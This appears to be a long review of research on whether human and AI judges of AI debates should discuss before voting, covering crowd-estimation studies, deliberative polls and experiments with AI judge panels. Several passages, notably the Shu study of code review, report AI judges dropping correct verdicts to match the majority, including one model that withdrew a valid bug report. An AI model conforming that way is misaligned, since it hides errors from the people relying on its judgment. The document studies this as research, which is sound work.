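Goyal and colleagues used a third event to examine what participants said. A language model rated 6,232 statements by 617 participants for support of the proposal, new ideas, and justification, which here meant examples or anecdotes. A group whose statements averaged halfway between neutral and supportive moved 0.8 points further toward the proposal on a 0–10 scale than a group whose statements averaged neutral. The link was stronger where speakers gave more justification, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

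This seems to conflict with the persuasive-arguments account, in which people shift their views because they hear arguments they didn't know. However, the model classified statements by whether they were new to the conversation, not to the listener. A familiar argument could also become persuasive once somebody gives an example from her own life.

People who said nothing about a proposal also moved with their group, though somewhat less. Everyone had the same briefing and the organisers assigned the groups at random, so the briefing can't easily explain why silent members followed the speakers in their own group. Some may have kept quiet because they already agreed with what they heard. But if listening is enough, judges might get much of the benefit by reading one another's reasons, without talking.

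### An AI debate compared with a briefing

None of these studies used an AI debate, so applying them to one is an inference. A debate gives judges both sides, as a briefing does, and adds rebuttal. In Queensland, campaigners had long warned that the road was damaging the coral reef, and many jurors dropped the claim after a witness told them that researchers had found no such damage. A debater arguing to keep the road open would have had good reason to cite that research. A good debate may therefore already produce much of the change that witnesses produced in Australia and Scotland, and discussion would then add less.

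But the jurors could also ask questions. When a witness said that residents used the track to reach cheaper shops in the south, jurors asked whether a trip to Cooktown, to the north, might cost less once transport was included. A judge who only reads a transcript can't ask about something both debaters left out. Organisers could collect each judge's questions and have both debaters answer them before the vote, without letting the judges confer.

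Debaters also have little reason to suggest an answer that would win for neither of them. The Queensland jurors who favoured closure proposed closing the road in stages over 10 to 15 years and improving access from another direction. In the health-assistant debate, a judge might suggest that the assistant explain its privacy rule before the girl asks anything. The debaters arguing for privacy and for parents could both overlook this, because each is rewarded for defeating the other.

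Both debaters also have a stake in winning. Two of the organisers in Queensland looked up answers to the jurors' questions. A panel could also have someone to look up disputed facts, such as how often clinics contact parents, but this would give the organisers more influence over what the judges believe.

The other judges' experience is harder to replace. A judge may reasonably give more weight to a panel member who was once a frightened teenager than to an AI debater's description of one. In *Reflective Democracy*, Goodin (2003) proposes that people can get some of the benefits of discussion alone, by imagining themselves in other people's positions. He means this to extend deliberation to millions of people who could never all talk to one another. Organisers could ask each judge to write a few sentences as the girl and a few as her parents before voting. That might help a judge who has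 overlooked one side, but it can't teach her how a clinic usually operates.

Organisers could find out how much the debate and the discussion each contribute by having every judge vote before reading the debate, after reading it, and after one further step. In a third of the panels, the judges would discuss the debate. In another third, they would read each other's written reasons, and in the rest, they would spend the same time thinking alone.

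## Whether conferring makes verdicts better

If judges vote before the debate, after it, and after a discussion, organisers can see how much each step changes the judges' opinions, but not whether the changes are improvements. On factual questions, researchers can compare a group's answers with the truth, and they have found that contact among members sometimes makes groups more accurate and sometimes only more confident. They can't make that comparison on contested value questions, so anyone who claims that conferring produces better verdicts has to say what "better" means.

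### Seeing other people's estimates

The average of many people's guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 40 percent of teenagers would stop asking a health assistant about contraception if it told their parents, and five judges estimate 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 percent. The judges are wrong by 18 points on average, but their average estimate, 46, is wrong by only 6. The squared error of the average estimate (36) always equals the judges' average squared error (380) minus the variance of their estimates (344).

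If the judges see one another's estimates and all adopt the average, every judge's error shrinks to 6 points, but the panel's average is no better than before. An outsider also loses information. The original estimates ranged from 20 to 70, which included the truth and showed how uncertain the panel was, while five identical answers of 46 miss the truth and hide that uncertainty.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues found this pattern among 144 students in Zurich (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). Groups of twelve answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. On two questions they saw no one else's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's answers. The students sat in separate cubicles, couldn't talk, and earned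 money for accurate estimates.

When students saw other people's answers, the spread of their estimates shrank sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students grew more confident.

A few enormous guesses complicate the result. The true number of murders was 198 and the students' median first guess was 170, but the enormous guesses raised the average to 838. Lorenz and colleagues judged accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which limits the effect of such guesses, but they showed the students the ordinary average. More importantly, the students couldn't explain their guesses to each other. The experiment is good evidence against showing judges a tally, but it doesn't test what happens when judges exchange reasons.

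Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015) were surprised by the Zurich result because earlier research on the Delphi method had found that feedback improved estimates. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, they let people discuss their estimates by text chat, and the estimates became more accurate.

### Groups that talk before they answer

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger experiment with face-to-face discussion, held at a public event in Buenos Aires in 2015. First, 5,180 people in the audience answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

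Averaging the answers that just four groups agreed on gave 49.2 percent less error than averaging 1,400 people's first answers. A second try doesn't explain this, because on questions the groups hadn't discussed, the error of the average answer fell by less than 3 percent from the first try to the second.

But one group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged three or more groups. Discussion had made answers more alike within each group, as in Zurich, while increasing the differences between the groups' averages, so combining groups cancelled errors that members of the same group shared. Averaging second answers from people who had all sat in different groups produced an error 26 percent lower than averaging those from the same number of people in fewer groups.

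The groups seem to have done more than average their guesses. Their agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by applying simple rules to the members' first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. In a follow-up, 100 students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" an average of 7.7 out of 10 as a description of what they had done, though people may like to describe themselves that way.

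The main comparison uses only four discussed questions and 280 groups, because most groups handed in incomplete answers. But the follow-up reproduced the main result, with four student groups beating the first answers of the whole Buenos Aires crowd. Carro and colleagues cite this research to explain why they used panels of only three or four people to judge AI debates.

### Why yes-or-no votes behave differently

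Two people who estimate 20 and 60 percent can compromise on 40, but a yes-or-no vote has no middle answer. Judges who learn that they are in the minority have a reason to switch, while those in the majority have little, so the majority tends to grow whether or not it is right.

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, tested this with 60 online groups of 20 people. One question was whether more or less than 60 percent of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. Participants voted, saw how the others had voted, and had two chances to change their answer. They earned more for correct answers.

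| First vote | Groups | More accurate afterwards | Less accurate afterwards | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 33 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Majority wrong | 26 | 4 | 17 | 5 |
| Even split | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On average, the share of correct votes rose by 9.3 percentage points in groups that began with a correct majority and fell by 6.3 points in groups that began with a wrong one. In one group, the share choosing the wrong answer rose from 53 percent to 74 percent, so anyone who saw only the final vote would have thought the group was fairly sure.

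People who were wrong changed their answers more often than people who were right (21 percent versus 13 percent). A difference like that is enough to improve a group's average numerical estimate, but it wasn't enough to improve the group's vote, because people in a wrong majority could see that most of the group agreed with them.

Asking for numbers before the vote doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues re-examined, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Their average estimate improved from 435 to 466 after they saw one another's answers. But the share who guessed below 600 rose from 74 to 84 percent, so a vote on whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories would have become less accurate. People with high estimates had moved toward the group's average, and some had dropped below 600.

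Becker and colleagues derive a general rule from this. If members keep moving toward a shared estimate, the majority grows unless the cut-off lies between the group's original median and that estimate. They checked the rule against three earlier sets of experiments, including those of Lorenz and of Gürçay, and it predicted the direction of change for 76 to 84 percent of the cut-offs they tried. It worked about as well in the experiments where people could chat.

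They advise groups that must vote to do so independently. When a group's answer can be a number, they advise members to discuss the question first and then average their private estimates. Members who can't avoid talking before a vote should share facts but not their opinions. This advice assumes that everyone agrees on what matters in the decision, and judges of the privacy proposal don't agree on that.

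The rule about majorities, however, applies whether or not there is a right answer. Suppose five judges rate the proposal 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10, so that the median and average are both 6. If each judge moves halfway toward the average, the ratings become 4.5, 5, 6, 6.5 and 8. The vote is still 3–2, but the two opponents are now at or just below the midpoint, and a little more movement will make it 5–0. Organisers should therefore expect a bigger majority after discussion even if nobody has offered a good argument.

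### How the results can all be true

Group members' answers converged in both the Zurich and Buenos Aires studies, but this did not clearly make a single group's pooled answer more accurate. The large gain that Navajas and colleagues found came from combining the answers of several groups that had argued separately. Becker and colleagues measured votes, where convergence enlarges a majority instead of moving people toward a middle value.

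Becker and colleagues count the average estimate as having improved in 72 percent of Lorenz's trials, although Lorenz and colleagues found no significant improvement. Both results can be true because Becker and colleagues counted every improvement, however small, while Lorenz and colleagues tested how much the error fell on their logarithmic scale.

The effect of conferring also depends on the group's initial judgments. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model in which the group's initial accuracy and diversity determine whether social influence helps, so the question has no general answer. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 people and similarly found that the effect depends on the initial estimates together with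 how concentrated influence is among a few members.

Organisers can't fully check these conditions, since they don't know the right answer. But if 15 judges need to estimate how many teenagers would stop asking, the Buenos Aires result favours splitting them into three groups and averaging the groups' estimates. If the question is yes or no, Becker and colleagues' results favour counting the votes the judges cast alone.

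### How sharing evidence can mislead a group

None of these experiments tracked which facts people shared. Bauer and Haret (2026) do this in *You All Need to Hear This*, using a mathematical model of a group choosing between A and B. In their example, five items of evidence support A and four support B, so A is by assumption the right answer. Three members each know three of the items and vote for the side that most of those three support.

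Members speak only if they disagree with the group's decision, and then disclose whatever they know in favour of their own side. The first vote is 2–1 for A. Member 3 disagrees and discloses two items for B that the others hadn't seen.

| | Known at the start | First vote | Known after disclosure | Second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 for A, 1 for B | A | 2 for A, 3 for B | B |
| Member 2 | 2 for A, 1 for B | A | 2 for A, 3 for B | B |
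| Member 3 | 1 for A, 2 for B | B | 1 for A, 2 for B | B |

Now everyone votes for B, so nobody has a reason to speak and the discussion ends. Members 1 and 2 never mention what they know in favour of A. If the members' items for A are all different, the panel collectively knew all five and still chose B unanimously.

Bauer and Haret then prove what happens in very large groups. Let *m* be the total number of items, *ℓ* the number that favour A, and *k* the number each member knows at the start. Each member's items are a random draw, A has more than half of all the items, and *k* is odd so that nobody starts undecided. As the group grows, the probability of each of these outcomes approaches 1:

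- If *k* is at most *m* − *ℓ*, the number of items for B, the group starts with a majority for A and ends at B.
- If *k* is above *m* − *ℓ* but below *m*(*m* − *ℓ* − 1)/*ℓ*, the group switches to B and then back to A.
- If *k* is above *m*(*m* − *ℓ* + 1)/*ℓ*, the group chooses A and keeps it.

When there are nine items and each member knows three, about 60 percent of members initially favour A, the right answer. An immediate vote in a large group would therefore almost certainly choose A. But if the members confer first, the many supporters of B, who together know all four items for B, disclose all four. No member knows more than three items for A, so everyone switches to B, the wrong answer.

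Members who know five items each will reach the right answer, because five lies between 4 and 5.4. Most supporters of A still switch to B when they hear the four items for B. But in a large group, a few people happen to know all five items for A and don't change their minds. They are now in the minority, so they disclose what they know, and everybody returns to A.

A small panel probably wouldn't recover. Only one in 126 members who know five items would know all five that favor A. A panel of 15 has about an 11 percent chance of including such a person, so if it starts with a correct majority, it will usually stop at B. Bauer and Haret think the conditions in which discussion does badly may be more realistic.

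In the simulations, a little initial knowledge did less harm when the evidence for A was somewhat harder to find. A's supporters then started in the minority, which gave them a reason to speak. The harm arises because members of a majority keep quiet. Organisers can correct this by asking every judge for the best points on both sides before anyone knows the result of the first vote.

The model is simple in that it gives every item equal weight and assumes members believe whatever they hear. An AI debate reduces the danger, because if the debaters have put all nine items in the transcript, the judges have nothing new to disclose. The danger remains for things the debaters didn't know, such as what happened to a judge's niece at a clinic. Even full disclosure wouldn't prove the verdict right, because on a question of values, the side with more arguments isn't necessarily the better side.

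### Closer to a fully considered opinion

One standard for a value verdict is how close it comes to what Luskin and colleagues call the judges' full-consideration attitudes. Nobody can observe these attitudes, so researchers can only measure things that ought to bring people closer to them.

Esterling, Neblo and Jewell (2025) worked with two serving US senators to recruit several hundred of the senators' constituents, then randomly assigned them to discuss immigration reform online, deliberate about it alone, or only receive information. Public discussion produced more benefits than deliberating alone on several measures. This is better evidence for conferring than studies in which everybody both reads and talks. But no such benefit shows that a judge has come closer to her fully considered opinion, because she can learn a great deal from a discussion and still miss the one argument that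 would have changed her mind.

The standard also doesn't favour agreement. Suppose that after full consideration five judges would rate the privacy proposal 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. If an hour of discussion moves them all to 7, the proposal still wins, but the 5–0 vote hides a disagreement that full consideration would not have removed. A 3–2 vote would be closer to their considered opinions.

Organisers could approximate the standard by giving a few judges two weeks, access to experts and the best arguments from earlier panels. They could then check whether ordinary panels' first or second ballots came closer to those judges' private ratings. The result would still depend on who chose the experts and arguments.

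### The same verdict from another panel

A verdict seems arbitrary if it depends on which panel heard the debate, so another standard is whether a second panel would decide the same way. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) studied something close to this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* They brought the same online jury together more than once to decide similar cases, but changed the names members saw so people didn't realise they had deliberated together before.

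Juries were as consistent as individuals, although the researchers had expected their decisions to vary with the course of their early conversations. Combining members' views without discussion made decisions less consistent. JD Supra, a legal commentary website, quotes the researchers' conclusion that trust in groups is well founded "but only when they deliberate".

However, Hu and colleagues found that the consistency came partly from group polarization, because discussion strengthened the initial majority's opinion. A jury that began with the same majority each time could therefore keep reaching the same verdict without reasoning well. The experiment also reconvened the same people, so it doesn't show whether different people would agree with them. In Buenos Aires, where the researchers compared different groups, discussion moved the groups' answers further apart, although those questions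 were factual.

Even perfect repeatability can be a bad sign. Suppose again that 60 percent of the public favours the privacy proposal and organisers draw panels of seven. If judges vote alone and the majority decides, two panels will agree 59 percent of the time. If discussion makes judges so cautious that the proposal passes only when at least six of the seven favoured it beforehand, two panels will agree 73 percent of the time. The second method is more repeatable, but about 84 percent of its panels will reject a proposal that most people support.

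### Disagreement along a single line

Some political scientists look for improvement in how people disagree. A majority vote can fail to produce a winner when there are three or more options, such as the assistant keeping the girl's questions private, telling her parents, or asking her permission before telling them.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Keep private | Ask permission | Tell parents |
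| Judge 2 | Ask permission | Tell parents | Keep private |
| Judge 3 | Tell parents | Keep private | Ask permission |

Keeping the questions private beats asking permission 2–1, asking permission beats telling the parents 2–1, and telling the parents beats keeping them private 2–1, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can decide the outcome. The cycle disappears if Judge 3 puts asking permission second, because asking permission then beats both alternatives. All three judges now see the options as running from more privacy to less, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Such rankings are called single-peaked.

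Christian List, Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean tested whether discussion has this effect in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using data from deliberative polls. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one common line. In the example, that share is two thirds before Judge 3 changes her ranking and 100 percent afterwards. In the polls, the share rose after deliberation, especially on issues that had received less public attention, although participants didn't generally agree more about which option was best. Bauer and Haret cite this work as evidence that deliberation can make preferences less prone to voting paradoxes.

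This helps when a panel has to choose among several rules, but not in an ordinary AI debate between two answers, because a vote between two options can't produce a cycle. A clear winner also isn't necessarily a good one. If everyone comes to see the problem as privacy against parental control, they may overlook something outside that trade-off, such as whether the assistant's medical advice is safe enough for a sixteen-year-old to act on without an adult.

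### Acceptance by the people bound by the verdict

When people disagree about values, they may still accept a decision because they think the procedure was fair. Researchers usually measure this by asking people whether a procedure seems fair and whether they would comply with its decisions. Participants in experimental juries for moderating online content thought the juries were fairer than the platforms' usual practices, but they disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform or only advise it.

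When a verdict will mainly affect people who weren't part of the discussion, such as the teenagers and parents who use the health assistant, they are the ones to ask about the procedure, rather than the participants. Developers could describe the same verdict to two groups of users, telling one that the judges voted alone and the other that they conferred first, and ask both groups what they think of the procedure. The most informative answers would come from users who disagree with the verdict, since those who like it have little reason to object to how it was reached.

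Acceptance also differs from merit. People may obey an unjust decision because they respect the institution that made it, or reject a good one because they distrust the company behind it. A developer that judged discussion methods only by acceptance might even choose one because it brought good publicity.

### Agreement on moral dilemmas

Agreement is the easiest result of a discussion to observe, but it doesn't necessarily mean the judges have found a better answer. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), Navajas and a partly different team studied when people agree on questions of value. At live events in two countries, more than 3,000 people read moral dilemmas and rated the acceptability of a controversial action and their confidence in that rating. They then discussed the dilemmas in groups of three and tried to agree on a rating.

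Groups that reached consensus often included two people who held extreme views without much confidence and one who was confident in a moderate view. These confident moderates had the most influence on the group's rating. The researchers suggest that they mediated between the other two.

Suppose three judges rate the privacy proposal 1, 5 and 9. If the judges at 1 and 9 are unsure and the judge at 5 is confident, they may well agree on something near 5. If the judges at 1 and 9 are confident and the one at 5 is not, they probably won't agree. The proposal, the debate and the ratings are the same in both cases, so the difference in agreement can't be evidence about the proposal. A confident moderate may have a carefully balanced view or may trust compromises too much.

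Experiments on factual questions support the same conclusion. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) note in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* that people who see one another's estimates can converge on a value far from the truth. Someone who didn't know the truth would see only that the group agreed. Judges of a contested value question are always in that position, so organisers who want to treat agreement as a reason for confidence need to know what produced it. If judges with opposite first votes can each name an argument that changed their rating, and judges on other panels find the same arguments persuasive, organisers have some reason for confidence beyond the agreement itself.

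## What happened when judges of AI debates conferred

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues published an experiment in which people read a debate between two AI systems, voted alone, discussed it with other judges, and voted again. They say earlier experiments with AI debate relied on one judge per debate. The questions were about science and technology, so the researchers could count right answers. The judges became more accurate after reading the debate. After conferring, they were more confident but no more accurate.

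### A debate, a vote, a chat and another vote

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and "mirror life" (biology built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words each.

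The judges came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. They first said what they believed about the broad topic, for example whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers wanted about half the judges to start with the right belief, so they dropped some responses at random when one side was too large. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how well the general public would do.

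After exclusions, 507 people remained in five conditions. In one, called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one answer. In two others, judges read a debate alone and then answered either the question it covered or a related one. In the last two, judges read a debate, voted, and then conferred with either other people or two AI models.

Groups of two to four judges talked by text chat for three to ten minutes. A coordinator, who was one of the researchers, posted neutral prompts to get everyone to take part. The judges didn't have to agree, and each gave a final answer privately. This was their third vote, after one before the debate and one between the debate and the discussion.

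### More confidence, the same accuracy

| | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferred with people: correct | 51.97% | 62.99% | 62.20% |
| Conferred with people: average confidence (0–100) | 56.3 | 65.8 | 71.1 |
| Conferred with two AI models: correct | 50.48% | 54.29% | 57.14% |
| Conferred with two AI models: average confidence (0–100) | 63.5 | 71.1 | 76.1 |

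The percentages in the first row correspond to 66, 80 and 79 of 127 judges. After the debate, 21 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and seven switched the other way. After the discussion, six switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one.

So few people switched that the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. If the judges had been independent of one another, the result would fit anything from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 5. Judges in the same chat influence one another, so the true range is probably wider. Even the 11-point gain from reading the debate wasn't statistically significant in this condition once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. The gain from reading was significant among the 92 judges who read a debate alone and answered the question it covered. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent.

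Thirteen judges switched answers during discussion. Of the 77 who had started with the right belief about the broad topic, four switched to the correct answer and five switched away from it. Of the 50 who had started with the wrong belief, two switched in each direction. Carro and colleagues don't report why the judges switched or whether they had been in their group's minority, so conformity could explain the switches as well as good arguments could.

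The persuasive-arguments account offers one reason why discussion changed so little. The judges had all just read the same six short speeches on 1970s aviation policy, an unfamiliar subject, and few would have had anything to add.

The rise in confidence is more worrying. Judges who heard from a single AI adviser also became more confident, going from 57 to 73 on the confidence scale, while their accuracy fell from 51.25 to 48.75 percent. Carro and colleagues compare the two results and suggest that discussion among judges, like a one-sided adviser, can raise confidence without improving judgment.

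Before the discussion, though, more confident judges were right more often. Among judges who had read a debate but not yet conferred, 61.3 percent were right overall, compared with 74.0 percent of those who put their confidence at 75 or higher. Organisers who want to use confidence on a factual question should therefore record it with the first ballot. On a contested value question, confidence can show only how firmly a judge holds a view, not whether she is right.

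### Why the voting figures don't show that voting is better

Carro and colleagues found their largest gains when they combined the judges' votes without any discussion. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.06 percent before the debate to 62.50 percent after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.83 to 65.28 percent. Both gains were statistically significant, but they don't show that judges should vote without conferring, because the experiment didn't compare the two approaches fairly.

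The researchers formed the voting groups after collecting the data, rather than running a separate voting condition. They made 72 groups of three from judges who had read the same debate, drawing on the condition without discussion and both conditions with it. More than half of these 216 judges went on to confer, so the voting result largely describes the same people as the conferring result, a few minutes before their discussion.

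The voting figures also count groups, while the conferring figures count individuals. When individual accuracy crosses 50 percent, the accuracy of a majority vote changes by more. Suppose each of three independent judges has a 45 percent chance of being right before a debate and a 58 percent chance after it. Their majority is then right 42.5 percent of the time before and 61.9 percent after, a gain of 19 points compared with 13 for each individual. The actual results were close to this example. Individual accuracy among the 216 voters rose by 13 points, not much more than the 11 points that the 127 conferring judges gained from the same step.

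Majority voting also started lower, at 43 percent compared with 52 percent for the conferring judges, so it had further to rise. The two finished almost level, at 62.50 and 62.20 percent. Confidence-weighted voting finished 3 points above plain majority voting, a difference of only two groups out of 72.

A fairer test could use the existing chats to compare how often each group's majority was right before and after its discussion, with a rule for ties. A new experiment could have some groups spend the same few minutes rereading the debate instead, to estimate how many switches would have happened without discussion.

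### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, which let them try arrangements they hadn't tested on people. They told each model to hold either the true or the false belief about the broad topic, and built panels of three or seven in which one belief outnumbered the other by one. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels drew on five models and gave members invented demographic profiles. The members shared their main points, replied to one another, and then gave a final verdict. Some uniform panels of three had to agree on that verdict.

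| Panel | Correct before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, agreement required | 50.78% | 48.96% | 44.04% |
| Three copies, no agreement required | 51.09% | 50.51% | 50.00% |
| Seven copies, no agreement required | 50.54% | 50.94% | 48.09% |
| Three diverse judges, no agreement required | 59.85% | 59.51% | 63.13% |
| Seven diverse judges, no agreement required | 61.26% | 58.26% | 64.29% |

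The first row counts panels, and the other rows count individual judges. Before the final verdict, each panel is counted by the majority of its members' votes. Two of the changes during discussion were statistically significant after correction: the fall when panels had to agree and the rise among seven diverse judges.

The number of panels with the right answer fell by 19, from 189 to 170 out of 386, but much of that fall may come from how the researchers scored panels that failed to agree. They counted all of these panels, about 4 percent of the total or roughly 16, as wrong. If most of them had started with a correct majority, few panels switched from the right answer to the wrong one. Requiring agreement still leaves a developer who needs a verdict worse off, but partly because some panels don't reach one.

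Panels of seven diverse judges lost about 3 points while reading the debate and then gained 6 when they conferred, so they finished 3 points above where they began. The diverse panels differed from the uniform ones in both their mix of models and their invented profiles, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

Conformity is much clearer in these panels than in the human data. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 percent.

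Being right did little to stop judges in the minority from giving up their answers. The next table shows how often they gave up correct answers and how often they gave up wrong ones.

| Panel | Minority judge goes from right to wrong | Minority judge goes from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

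In uniform panels, minority judges instructed to hold the true belief abandoned it more often than those instructed to hold the false belief abandoned theirs, even though the first group was more confident. Carro and colleagues think this could challenge Irving's claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The stronger result is that diversity reversed the pattern in panels of seven.

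The researchers call their results on panels preliminary. They wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. The questions needed specialist knowledge but not long chains of reasoning, so results might differ on harder tasks. The AI judges were also told both to answer from an assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. These instructions somewhat conflict, so some of what looks like stubbornness or persuasion may reflect which instruction a model followed.

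In earlier experiments on disputed claims, Rahman and colleagues had also sorted human judges by their prior beliefs and instructed AI judges to hold one belief or the other. Carro and colleagues report that Rahman's AI judges outperformed people when they had detailed personas, while their own AI judges were about as accurate as people. They suspect the difference depends on how far an assigned belief overrides what a model already knows.

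### Agreement without persuasion

A panel can reach agreement quickly without learning anything. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven AI models from seven companies judge whether pieces of code were correct. The models first voted without seeing one another's answers. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six's latest verdicts with a short extract of their reasons, then voted again.

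On the 291 pieces of code that all seven models judged in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent after one exchange. The majority's accuracy rose from 91.8 to 92.4 percent, a gain of two correct verdicts. Of the votes that models changed in the first exchange, 96.3 percent moved toward the majority the model had been shown.

The exchange also removed dissent that could have flagged wrong verdicts. Before it, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one model dissented on 16 of those. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, all unanimously. In one case, a model had correctly spotted a bug but withdrew its objection on the grounds that most of the reviewers had found the code correct.

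To find the cause, Shu repeated the first exchange with parts removed. The comparison covers the 280 pieces of code that the models judged in every version.

| What the models saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote, before any exchange | 43.2% |
| Nothing from the others, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
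| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Asking the models to look again, without any contact between them, produced about four fifths of the increase in unanimity. Sharing reasons along with verdicts added only 4.3 percentage points to the effect of sharing verdicts alone. Even that small addition might not be due to persuasion, since a longer prompt can itself affect a model's answer. When the verdicts were random, the models still moved toward the side with the majority.

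Shu lost more than half of the original 600 pieces of code because at least one model gave an answer that the software couldn't read. This happened most often with code that had divided the panel, so the remaining pieces were easier than average, and the experiment provides little evidence about the hardest ones. One model caused most of the losses, and the result was much the same without it.

Teger and Pruitt found that people also shift when they see only others' positions, so the effect of seeing verdicts alone isn't unique to machines. It is less clear that people would agree so much more after only being asked to look again. Still, the finding strengthens the case for including panels that vote twice without talking, because an experimenter who tested only the full exchange would have credited the discussion with agreement that mostly formed without it.

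### Pooling what each judge noticed

Discussion looks more useful when the judges have to find something. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon asked panels of AI models to identify the faulty steps in long solutions to competition maths problems. Each juror first made its own list of errors. In one version, a moderator then chose who should speak, asked jurors to defend or withdraw particular claims, and ended the discussion when nothing new came up. The moderator was also an AI model, and it wasn't shown the problem or the solution, to keep it from steering the panel toward its own answer.

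The researchers scored each panel from 0 to 100 on how well it caught faulty steps and left sound ones alone. Three copies of one model scored 82.3 after discussion, 13 points higher than the best of the three alone. A majority vote, which marked a step as faulty only if most jurors had flagged it, scored roughly 9 to 26 points lower than discussion across the six panels tested. Jurors often noticed different errors, so majority voting discarded many correct findings.

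But most of the improvement came from having several independent readings of the same solution, rather than from discussion. When Wang and colleagues accepted every error that any juror had listed, they did better than with discussion in two of the six panels and worse in four. When a single model read all the lists and merged them, the panel of three copies scored 80.3, only 2 points less than after discussion.

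This helps explain why uniform panels did well here and badly in Carro and colleagues' experiment. When one juror finds an error, the others can check it, but a dissenter has less to point to when the jurors are choosing between two statements. The models' settings also made the copies' answers vary, so each copy could notice something different.

Collecting separate judgments helps less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked a small AI model the same questions several times and took the majority answer. A single answer was right 46.3 percent of the time, the majority of three 47.5 percent, and the majority of five 48.2 percent. On a scale where 0 means that errors are independent and 1 means that they always coincide, the errors of this model and larger models in the same family scored between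 0.94 and 0.97. Panels that mixed models from different developers also did worse than independent judges would have.

For comparison, five independent judges who are each right 70 percent of the time have a correct majority about 84 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70 percent, however many judges the organisers add.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of AI judges argue over their verdicts, and some weak judges became much more accurate when paired with strong ones, in one case by almost 32 percentage points. The researchers warn against attributing these gains to the discussion. When their software couldn't read a judge's first answer, it recorded an "A", and they didn't track how often that happened. Some judges who seemed to change their minds may only have been giving their first readable answer.

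### AI models on moral dilemmas

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave AI models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. These questions had no answer key, and the researchers chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. In one post, a woman had told off her partner after he accepted his daughter's thanks for a dinner that the couple had paid for from their joint account. The models had to decide whether she, he, both or neither was at fault, or say that they needed more information.

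The models worked in pairs. Each first gave a verdict and its reasons without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and responded again, for up to four rounds in all. Their instructions were to put finding the correct verdict first and not to change their minds only to reach agreement.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | How often each model changed its first verdict |
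|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The published percentages for Claude and Gemini add up to slightly more than 100. In the other two pairs, the final verdict depended mostly on which model changed its verdict. GPT and Gemini settled 290 dilemmas after first disagreeing. GPT changed its verdict in only six of them, so Gemini adopted GPT's original verdict in at least 284. Agreement alone can't show whether GPT had the better reasons in those cases.

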